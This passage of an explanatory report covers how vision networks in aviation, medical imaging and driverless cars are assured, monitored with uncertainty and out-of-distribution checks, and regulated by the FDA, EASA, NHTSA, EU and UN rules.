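Covering every combination would be impossible, since eight parameters with five ranges each give 390,625. But many combinations can't occur. An aircraft on a standard 3-degree descent, for example, is about 105 metres up when it is 2 km from touchdown. EASA therefore lets developers make the range of one parameter depend on another. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) objects that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the domain, and proposes a method. The gap is serious because a condition that nobody lists, such as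 a resurfaced runway with no markings yet, may be missing from both the training images and the tests.

The developer then has to show that the data cover the domain. Daedalean's test images included some runways that weren't in the training set, because a network might learn the surroundings of a familiar runway, much as the chest X-ray classifiers learned to recognise hospitals. A separate group prepared the test images, and nobody labelled them until testing began.

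EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse the network could be in use than in the test. For n independent test cases, a standard limit is:

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here δ is the chance that the limit is wrong. With 10,000 cases and δ at 5%, the true error rate could be up to 1.2 percentage points above the test result. If the test has no errors, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.03%. Other limits depend on how many different functions the network could have learned, but for large networks they are often too loose to be useful. All these limits assume that the aircraft will meet the same mix of conditions as in the test. They also assume that the cases are independent, so a thousand images from one approach count as much closer to one case than to a thousand.

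The last number in the chain is the failure budget. European rules for large aircraft allow a hazardous failure roughly once in 10 million flight hours, and engineers divide that allowance among the parts that could cause it. They normally estimate failure rates only for hardware, because software doesn't wear out. They control errors in software through careful development. EASA also wants the developer of a neural network to estimate how often the network fails.

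In an invented example, the budget allows one undetected case of badly wrong guidance in a million landings, and the developer gives half of it to the network and its monitor. If the network gives badly wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000, the monitor may miss at most one in 2,000 of those failures. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the monitor would have to catch about 6,000 network failures in a row, which would take about 6 million approaches to collect.

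Errors in single images matter less than errors that persist. At 30 images a second, a one-minute approach produces 1,800 images, and if the network misread one in 1,000 at random, about five approaches in six would include at least one error. Daedalean's software combines position estimates over time, so a single estimate that suddenly places the aircraft off to one side has little effect. But if the network mistakes the same patch of tarmac for the start of the runway throughout the approach, the estimates will all be wrong in the same way, and combining them won't correct the error.

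### What developers, pilots and investigators should be able to find out

EASA asks for different explanations for different people. Developers and certifiers need explanations that help them trace outputs to inputs, find remaining bias and check for unintended behaviour. Daedalean used saliency maps to look for signs that the network relied on markings found on only one runway or on objects beside it. A better test, as with the markers on chest X-rays, would be to remove the marking or object from the image and measure how far the predicted runway corners move.

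For a Level 1A system, EASA asks for nothing beyond the existing rules for cockpit displays. Daedalean's display still explains its guidance well by showing the pilot an enlarged image of the runway with the detected corners marked. If the marks are in the right place, the guidance is correct, so the pilot can check the network's answer directly instead of guessing what a heatmap means. From Level 1B up, EASA expects explanations that are relevant, timely and valid, because the pilot has to decide whether to follow a suggestion or let an action continue.

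Investigators need a recording of the system's inputs, outputs and interactions with the pilot. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power. But the runway example allows a system that is short of storage to record only its outputs, or only the moments when it was uncertain or disagreed with another sensor. If the network made an error confidently, the recording might then contain no images for investigators to rerun the network on.

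### Uncertainty that matches the errors

EASA requires the system to monitor its inputs, its outputs and its confidence in them. These monitors run on each image as it arrives, whereas checks on screening results may take years to reveal missed cancers. When Daedalean's system detects an unfamiliar image or high uncertainty, it switches off its guidance, and the pilot lands by looking out of the window.

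A confidence estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 90% happen about 90% of the time. It also has to be sharp, with small uncertainty when the prediction warrants it. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but not sharp, so the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to do both. The researchers, from Stanford University and the Airbus company A3, which supported the work, used about 10,000 runway images for training and 1,261 for validation. For each corner, the network predicts a position and a standard deviation σ, the typical size of its error in pixels. In its standard form, the training penalty for each coordinate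 is:

penalty = error² ÷ 2σ² + ln σ

If the error is 2 pixels, a σ of 1 gives a penalty of 2.0, a σ of 2 gives 1.2 and a σ of 10 gives 2.3. Both overconfidence and excessive caution give a higher penalty than an accurate σ.

The best network's average error was 0.50 pixels, and the smallest network's was 0.80. Networks with a more conventional final stage had errors of 1.46 pixels or more. All ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The smallest network was slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggest that a safety-critical version might need standard deviations about 20% larger. They give two descriptions of how they divided the images. One is a random split, which could put the same runway in both the training and validation sets, so the errors might be larger on new runways.

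### A check based on the runway's shape

Valentin and colleagues don't rely on σ alone, because a network can be confident and badly wrong on an unfamiliar image. They added a monitor adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers check whether the signals from different satellites agree. It works as follows:

1. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, given the runway's known dimensions.
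2. It calculates where the corners would appear in the image from that position.
3. It compares these with the network's corners, divides each difference by the predicted σ, and adds up the squares, with a correction for the fitting.
4. If the total is too large, no plausible position fits the corners, and the system rejects the whole set.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and fitting a position and orientation uses six, leaving two. The probability that a correct prediction exceeds a threshold t is then e^(−t/2), so a threshold of 13.8 rejects about one good image in 1,000. If the model is overconfident and the real errors are 20% larger than σ implies, the same threshold rejects about eight in 1,000.

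To test the monitor, the researchers simulated a fault in which the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The totals for these faulty cases were clearly separate from those for the normal ones, which shows that the monitor can detect a large error in the runway's apparent length. But the researchers inserted the same fault every time, so the test doesn't show how often the monitor would catch the network's own errors. They also say the system needs further testing on real-world images.

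In effect, this check detects only runways with an impossible shape, so it misses one with a possible shape in the wrong place. If the network shifts all four corners sideways together, they may still fit an aircraft slightly further to the left. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated ones.

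### Detecting unfamiliar images

It is much harder to check whether an image resembles the training images than whether an aircraft is within its permitted altitude. The altitude check takes one comparison, but a 512 by 512 colour image contains 786,432 values, and almost any of them can vary harmlessly.

For this, EASA points to a detector from its work with Daedalean. Daedalean used ODIN, a method that Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant described in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018). A classifier gives each class a score sᵢ, and ODIN calculates its confidence as:

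confidence = largest value of exp(sᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ ÷ T)

ODIN uses a large constant, T, to reduce the usual overconfidence. It also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that should raise the confidence, then recalculates it. Confidence tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to separate. In one of Liang's tests, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. But the researchers had tuned the method with examples of unfamiliar images, and a developer can't collect examples of every kind of unfamiliar image.

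Harry Anthony and Konstantinos Kamnitsas tested a related method on medical images in *On the Use of Mahalanobis Distance for Out-of-Distribution Detection with Neural Networks for Medical Imaging* (2023). Their monitor records the network's internal activity z for a new image and measures its distance from the average activity μ for the training images:

distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

C describes how the activity normally varies, so an unusual combination of values counts for more than ordinary variation. The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays without devices such as pacemakers, then tested whether the monitor could detect X-rays that showed such devices. Which layer worked best depended on what was unfamiliar about the image. A hospital could therefore choose the layer that best detects pacemakers and still miss an unfamiliar tumour, such as the mass the software overlooked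 in the Dutch chest X-ray study.

### Conformal prediction, with nine landings

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns a model's estimate into a range with a guaranteed chance of containing the truth. The developer keeps back n cases that the model didn't train on and ranks the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. For a guarantee of at least 1 − α, the threshold is the error with rank k:

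k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose a landing system's sideways errors on nine held-out approaches were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.6 metres. For 80% coverage, the margin is the eighth-smallest error, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. That error is 1.4 metres, so on the next approach the system reports its estimate plus or minus 1.4 metres.

If the next approach is the same kind of case as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, the error is at most 1.4 metres, so the range contains the true position at least 80% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor network, though its range will be wide.

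As described, the range is the same width for every image. To make it a useful monitor, the developer can divide each error by the network's σ for that image before ranking the results. If the threshold is 1.5, an image with a σ of 0.4 metres gets a range of plus or minus 0.6 metres, while a hazy one with a σ of 4 metres gets plus or minus 6 metres. The system can switch off its guidance whenever the range is too wide for a safe landing.

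Stronger guarantees need more held-out approaches. Coverage of 99.9% takes at least 999, and a failure rate of one in 10 million would take almost 10 million. With fewer, k is larger than n, so the method can't give a finite range.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, which means that the held-out cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Suppose all nine approaches were flown in clear air, and haze then doubles every error. The fixed range of 1.4 metres now contains the true position only if the error in clear air would have been 0.7 metres or less. That covers five of the ten places, so coverage falls from 80% to about 50%, while the system still reports 80%. Using images from a single approach causes a similar problem, because they resemble each other more than they resemble images from the next approach.

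Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average across all cases. If 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show disease, a method with 95% coverage can be wrong about 50 X-rays, and all 50 could be from diseased patients. Half of the diseased patients would then get the wrong result. A developer can guarantee coverage for diseased cases by setting a separate threshold for them, but needs enough diseased cases to set it.

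### A monitor for camera-driven cars

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) study a monitor for cars that a single network drives from camera images. The monitor uses the most recent images to predict what will happen next and estimate the probability that the car will stay on the track. They calibrated it with conformal prediction and tested it on a simulated racing car, small physical cars and a simulated cart balancing a pole.

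Small errors build up as the monitor predicts further ahead, so its predicted images resemble its training images less and less. Mao and colleagues deal with this shift by adjusting part of the monitor during use, without new labels. They report that the adjusted monitors stayed accurate and had substantially fewer false positives. They also found that a calibrated probability was easier to predict over long periods than a simple verdict of safe or unsafe.

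The results suggest that a monitor can give useful warnings even when the driving network has no separate stages to inspect. But a toy car on a track encounters few of the unexpected situations that occur on a city street. The adjustment is also a regulatory problem, because EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that stay fixed after approval. If the monitor changes, the threshold set on the old held-out cases may no longer guarantee the same coverage.

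### When the monitor and the network fail together

A monitor replaces the human supervisor in the formula for harmful misses. A monitor that catches 99.9% of artificial faults might catch a much smaller share of the network's own errors, because whatever causes the network to fail may also cause the monitor to fail. In the invented landing budget, the network fails on one approach in 1,000. If the monitor misses 1% of those failures, undetected errors will occur once in 100,000 landings, which is 20 times the allowed rate.

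How likely this is depends on where the monitor gets its information. The network's σ comes from the same image and training, so σ may be small even if the network has learned to mistake a taxiway for a runway. An unfamiliarity detector that uses the network's internal activity has much the same weakness, because it can't detect a feature the network ignores. The check on the runway's shape is better because the runway's dimensions come from a survey rather than the image, but it still depends on the network to locate the corners.

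A satellite position is more independent, because glare and misleading paint don't affect it. EASA suggests comparing the runway system's output with satellite navigation and, where available, with the radio landing system. Either could reveal the sideways shift that the shape check can't detect, if its own error is smaller than the shift. But if satellite navigation were accurate and reliable enough to catch every dangerous error, the aircraft would need the camera less.

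Even a perfect monitor only detects that something is wrong. Daedalean's system can switch itself off in clear daylight because a pilot is flying and can see the runway. At Level 3, the aircraft would need another way to land, or enough fuel and working equipment to climb away and try elsewhere. The developer would also have to include the chance that this fallback fails in the failure budget.

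## What the law requires of an imaging device and of a driverless car

To sell software like IDx-DR in the United States, a company must give the FDA clinical evidence before any clinic uses it. Driverless taxis there need no federal permission to operate if the vehicles meet the ordinary safety standards, because those standards don't cover how well software drives. European law requires advance approval for both. None of the device or vehicle laws entitles patients or passengers to an explanation of each decision, and hardly any set a numerical standard for robustness.

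### Two routes through the FDA

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most imaging software is in Class II, where the agency can set special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. Manufacturers usually bring these devices to market through a 510(k) submission, which must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

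IDx-DR was the first device of its kind, so it had no predicate and took the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it also writes the special controls for later products of the same type. For example, in a letter about EyeArt, a rival retinal program, the FDA (2020) responded to the 510(k) submission under the device type it had created for IDx-DR two years earlier.

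Software that reports normal mammograms or chest X-rays by itself would probably need a De Novo request too. The FDA already has a device type for triage software, which alerts doctors to urgent scans. But the definition of that type excludes software that removes cases from the reading queue, as autonomous reporting of normal scans is meant to do.

### The controls on autonomous retinal software

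eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the federal food and drug regulations, sets special controls for retinal software. The manufacturer must describe its algorithm in full, base its software tests on an analysis of possible hazards, and plan for the failure of any component that could produce a wrong report. It must also have a training programme for operators and show that the training works.

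Clinical tests must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the expected conditions of use, with a confidence interval for each. They must also measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. This is the closest the rule comes to requiring a robustness test. If a trial includes several images from one patient, the analysis can't treat them as independent cases without a good reason. The instructions must summarise these results and warn clinics not to use the device for other diseases.

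The rule sets no minimum accuracy. The company and the FDA agreed on the accuracy targets in the IDx-DR trial. This flexibility is sensible, since an acceptable miss rate depends on the disease and on how many people would otherwise go unexamined. But it means a clinic can't assume every authorised product meets the same standard.

The rule also does not require the software to explain individual results. The full description of the algorithm is for the FDA's reviewers, and the controls do not mention shortcuts. A manufacturer could meet these controls with a single network that takes in pixels and outputs a referral directly.

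### Agreeing on software updates in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their risks.

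Suppose the maker of a retinal program wants to add a second camera. Its plan might require a test on 500 new patients and a sensitivity no more than two percentage points lower than with the first camera. The company can release the update without another submission only if the program passes. Such a plan suits foreseeable changes, but it can't cover turning a pneumonia detector into a program that reports normal X-rays by itself.

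The FDA has begun to include these plans in its definitions of device types. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*, an order effective from 17 June 2026 places in Class II machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiology images and has a change plan. Later products of this type can use the 510(k) route.

### European device classes and notified bodies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. These boundaries are open to interpretation. Oxipit's ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays, has a Class IIb certificate, although missing a lung tumour can cause death.

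In Europe, organisations called notified bodies, rather than an agency like the FDA, review imaging software from Class IIa upwards. National authorities designate these organisations, which include TÜV SÜD and BSI, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical documents, including the clinical evidence. For Classes IIa and IIb, it may examine only a sample of the company's products. Certificates last up to five years, with surveillance audits at least once a year.

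Outsiders learn much less from this process than from an FDA decision. The regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices. The FDA published a summary of its IDx-DR decision, so anyone can see which trial the agency relied on. Unless Vara's mammogram product is in Class III, Vara didn't have to publish an equivalent when it received its certificate.

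### The AI Act treats devices and cars differently

The EU's AI Act will add requirements for "high-risk" systems. A medical device counts as high-risk if it uses AI and needs assessment by a notified body. This covers nearly all diagnostic imaging software. The EU has deferred these requirements for products until 2 August 2028.

Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for clinics to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and, "where applicable", describe any features that help explain the output. Article 86 creates a separate right to an explanation of individual decisions. It covers uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

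Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. People must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The article requires two people to confirm each result only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. A radiologist who monitors a screening site's figures without checking each result, and who can switch the software off, might therefore satisfy Article 14, though no court has decided this. The earlier calculation of detection delays showed that this radiologist could still fail to notice a doubling of missed cancers for years.

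Article 15 requires a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Where appropriate, the system must have measures to prevent, detect or control attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical thresholds and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

Articles 13 to 15 don't apply directly to cars. The Act puts vehicles and aircraft in a separate group whose own safety laws take precedence, and the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA's proposals for aviation follow this model. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices into the same group. If that becomes law, the three articles will apply to imaging software only through future device rules.

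Patients may also be able to get an explanation under the EU's data protection law, which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that significantly affects them and was made entirely by a computer. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A normal result issued without a radiologist might count as such a decision. But a company could probably comply by explaining how the score and threshold work, which wouldn't tell a woman why the software missed her tumour.

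### American cars certify themselves

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover brakes, lights, crash protection and similar features. NHTSA doesn't approve models before they go on sale, but it investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to comply. According to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026), the main legal limit is that a manufacturer mustn't issue a certificate if reasonable care would give it reason to know the certificate is false or misleading.

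The standards don't cover driving ability partly because the law requires them to be objective, so different laboratories must get the same result from the same test. Stopping distance can be tested this way, but it is much harder to write a repeatable test for whether a car is cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project with an SAE affiliate to develop the first standards for driving ability, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, expects them by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029.

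A robotaxi built from an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard without any federal official examining its driving software. Meeting the standards is difficult for vehicles designed without those controls.

### The Zoox exemption

Zoox, owned by Amazon, makes a robotaxi with inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Zoox self-certified the vehicle in 2022, and NHTSA questioned whether the vehicle complied. After about two years of deadlock, Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

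NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wiping. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The legal test was whether the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards.

That test didn't include the driving software. NHTSA notes in its decision that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the driver, and that it has no authority to demand better driving when it decides on an exemption (quoted in Axios, *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, 2026). The agency can ask whether the vehicle stops as quickly as one with a brake pedal, but it can't refuse an exemption because the vehicle might fail to detect something it should stop for.

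In July, Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). Zoox still received the exemption that month.

NHTSA has some control over the software through the conditions it attached to Zoox's exemption. Zoox has to report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures, and it can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems. An exempt robotaxi therefore gets closer federal supervision of its driving than one that complies with every standard.

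### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla has avoided those conditions by certifying the Cybercab itself. It began charging for rides in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind the certification and the extent to which Tesla decided that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver.

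The brake standard is the clearest difficulty because it requires a foot control, which the Cybercab doesn't have. NHTSA followed up with 21 questions that Tesla had to answer under oath, including whether it had fitted a temporary steering wheel and pedals for certification and then removed them. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) gives the amount at stake as $139 million. According to Centrum.cz, that is the maximum fine for failing to answer properly, not a penalty for putting the car on the road.

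Tesla met the deadline of 30 October but asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. The main public document is a 30-page guide for emergency services. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that, according to the guide, the car can operate in moderate rain, fog or snow. NHTSA is already investigating whether Tesla's supervised software can recognise poor visibility. But the certification inquiry concerns equipment such as pedals and mirrors, so Tesla could pass it without showing that the Cybercab's cameras work in fog.

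NHTSA hadn't found any violation when Tesla replied, and the fleet has kept growing. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports 773 Cybercabs on the Texas register on 17 November, though some may not carry passengers. Tesla has invited selected customers to buy one and plans the first deliveries for December. Zoox's exemption forbids it to sell vehicles to the public.

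### Crash reports, recalls and state permits

Federal regulators don't approve driverless cars in advance, so they rely on finding problems afterwards. Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the 2025 version, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and minor ones monthly. The reports don't include miles driven, so they aren't enough on their own to calculate a crash rate, and companies can ask to withhold the description of what happened. In a letter to NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data.

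NHTSA can also make a manufacturer recall vehicles with a safety defect, even if they meet every standard. That power covers driving software, as Waymo's recalls over school buses and closed lanes show. But NHTSA can use it only after someone has found the defect.

States decide who may operate on their roads, and their demands vary. Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to have state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. According to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026), a company must declare that it complies with federal rules, carry insurance, fit a recording device and ensure that the car can reach a safe state after a failure. Texas can suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

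California examines more before deployment. Its Department of Motor Vehicles requires a description of the operational design domain, evidence of testing and a recorder that keeps at least the 30 seconds before a collision. A company that charges for rides also needs a permit from the state's utilities commission. Quartz (2026) reports that Zoox still needed approval from both agencies after its federal exemption. The state can also act quickly when something goes wrong, as it did in suspending Cruise's permits and stopping Waymo's freeway service.

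### The United Nations regulation

Many countries outside North America require type approval, meaning a government authority must approve a vehicle model before it can be sold. Much of the technical detail comes from a United Nations forum in Geneva, which adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026.

The rules aren't yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation, provisionally No. 185, therefore can't take effect before late January 2027, and it will fail if more than a fifth of the parties to the treaty object.

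The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human and record safety data. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report how they perform.

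American companies won't have to follow the type-approval rules at home, because the United States doesn't belong to the treaty behind them. The forum adopted a parallel set of rules for countries outside that treaty, such as the United States and China. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists similar duties under the parallel rules, including a full safety case. Countries that voted for the parallel rules have to consider them for their own law but don't have to adopt them unchanged.

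"Competent" is hard to test without a numerical definition. An older UN regulation, No. 157, provides one for Level 3 systems on motorways. If another car cuts in, the system has to avoid any collision that a model driver could have avoided. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 mph, a car travels about 31 metres before the model driver begins to brake. The standard is demanding because the model driver reacts faster than people often do to an unexpected hazard at night, but it covers only a few situations.

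The EU has had rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They set an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer can justify a different measure. At an average of 25 mph, the target equals one death per 250 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a vehicle meets it from road data alone would take 750 million miles without a death, almost three times Waymo's total by June 2026. An approval authority therefore has to rely mainly on simulation, track tests and the safety case. The rules also limit how many vehicles can be approved, to 1,500 of each model a year according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026).

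### Britain's careful and competent driver

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require authorisation before a car can legally drive itself. The vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it. The government must publish safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

This standard is higher than that of the average driver in Waymo's comparison, and it is harder to measure. The Act leaves the method of measurement to the safety principles and later regulations. The government has planned for the full scheme to be working in the second half of 2027.

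A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driver's seat as a reserve can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is in control. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it hides or falsifies important safety information. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find the cause rather than to assign blame. They could demand the kind of evidence that investigators obtained from Uber after the Tempe crash.

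### What the engineering standards ask

The laws leave much of the detail to engineering standards. ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, grades hazards from A to D by how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and whether the driver could prevent the harm. A potentially fatal fault in everyday driving is graded B if nearly every driver could control it, and D if more than one in ten couldn't. Removing the driver can therefore raise the grade of an unchanged fault. For grade D, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. This target doesn't cover errors made by a working network, such as mislabeling a pedestrian.

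ISO 21448 covers failures like the mislabelling of the pedestrian in Tempe. The developer lists situations in which a working system could be dangerous, tests the system in them, and keeps searching for new ones until the remaining risk meets a limit that the developer has set and justified. The list for the Tempe car should have included people crossing away from a crosswalk. ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification published in 2024, extends this work to AI. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the network, provide evidence that the data are suitable, and monitor the system after release.

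UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, is specifically for vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the work on it. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists hundreds of topics for the safety case to address. The company must also track signs that an assumption has failed, such as its vehicles illegally passing school buses more often than it expected. But the standard doesn't set a minimum number of miles or an acceptable crash rate.

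No American federal law requires a robotaxi company to follow any of the four standards. They become binding when a carmaker writes them into a supplier's contract or a government refers to them in its rules. A court may also treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The 19 evidence criteria that NVIDIA's researchers drew partly from these standards have even less legal force. Under European medical device law, however, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard, such as ISO 14971 on risk management, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

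### Who is liable

In the United States, an injured patient or pedestrian usually sues under state law. The Supreme Court decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance doesn't generally protect a manufacturer from such claims, because the FDA had judged the device equivalent to an older one rather than safe in its own right. No federal rule makes the developer automatically responsible when software works alone. IDx-DR's maker accepted liability by contract, but another company could leave more of it with the clinic.

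The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or the causal link is likely, the court must presume it. A company that can't explain its network's decision may therefore lose a case it could have defended with good records. This gives developers a financial reason to keep such records, even where safety law doesn't require an explanation.

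Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car first pays the person injured in a crash and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to find out whether a camera, a network or a remote worker failed.

| Regime | Evidence examined before use? | Explanation of single decisions? | Robustness level in numbers? | Who is liable without a supervisor? |
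|---|---|---|---|---|
| US imaging (FDA) | Yes, by the FDA | No | No fixed level; endpoints agreed for each device | Depends on state law and contracts |
| EU imaging | Yes, by a notified body | Not in device law; data protection law may help | No, and none in the AI Act | Manufacturer for defects; clinic for its own mistakes |
| US driving | Not the driving software at federal level; varies by state | No | No | Depends on state law |
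| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes, by an approval authority | No, but data recording | No overall crash rate; "competent" driver | Left to national law |
| EU driverless vehicles | Yes, by an approval authority | No, but data recording | Indicative target of one death per 10 million hours | National traffic law; manufacturer for defects |
| Great Britain, driving | Yes, by the government | No, but official inspectors | Not in the Act; "careful and competent" driver | Insurer first, then whoever was at fault |

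### The dispute over review before use

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology software company, petitioned the FDA to relax its review of four types of software that help radiologists detect, diagnose or prioritise disease. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that already had a 510(k) clearance could have launched further products without a new one if it monitored them after release, trained users and published more information. The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026.

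Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that slow approval harms patients too. It cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the United States by 2033, and says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the country. The company says the rules suit narrow products rather than programs that look for more than 100 findings at once. Its nine FDA clearances cover only 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans. It suspects that manufacturers drop findings from their products to satisfy reviewers, which leaves no public record of what patients have lost.

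The argument is serious, but the company has a commercial interest in it, and review hasn't kept new devices off the market. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. Most comments on the petition opposed it. RSNA, the radiologists' society that had objected to autonomous AI in 2020, pointed out that the exemption would have let entirely new products, including ones with novel designs and data sources, into clinics without review.

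The FDA refused the petition for several reasons. One clearance doesn't show that a manufacturer can develop the next product properly, because each disease needs suitable patients, data and a reference standard. Software that marks a suspicious region also needs different tests from software that rates one. The petition required plans for monitoring products after release but gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans.

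The FDA also reported that it had put every submission under one product code on hold over several years, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance. Harrison.ai takes this as a sign that the agency's demands need another look. The figure is also consistent with the demands being justified, since a hold is a request for more information. Data on how many products later changed or failed would help.

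The FDA's argument most relevant to unsupervised use is that radiologists may not learn the true diagnosis until after the software has caused a mistake. In screening mammography, finding out often takes a biopsy. The agency was responding to the petitioner's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a product became unsafe. The experiments on automation bias support the agency, because readers found fewer cancers when the software had missed them. If radiologists can't reliably catch errors on images they read, monitoring after release is an even weaker substitute for review when nobody reads the images.

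Harrison.ai also wants the FDA to rely mainly on tests of the software alone, instead of studies in which several radiologists read the same cases with and without it. For supervised software, this would remove the studies that can reveal automation bias. The proposal makes more sense for autonomous software, since no reader's behaviour affects the result, but the tests would have to use new patients in working clinics.

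In driving, by contrast, critics want a review that doesn't exist. Cathy Chase, head of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that the government is favouring mass deployment although "there's no evidence yet that they're safe". Waymo's injury record is good evidence against that as a general claim, but Zoox and Tesla have no comparable record. Supporters of the present system can fairly reply that no review could have measured Waymo's crash rate before its cars had driven millions of miles.

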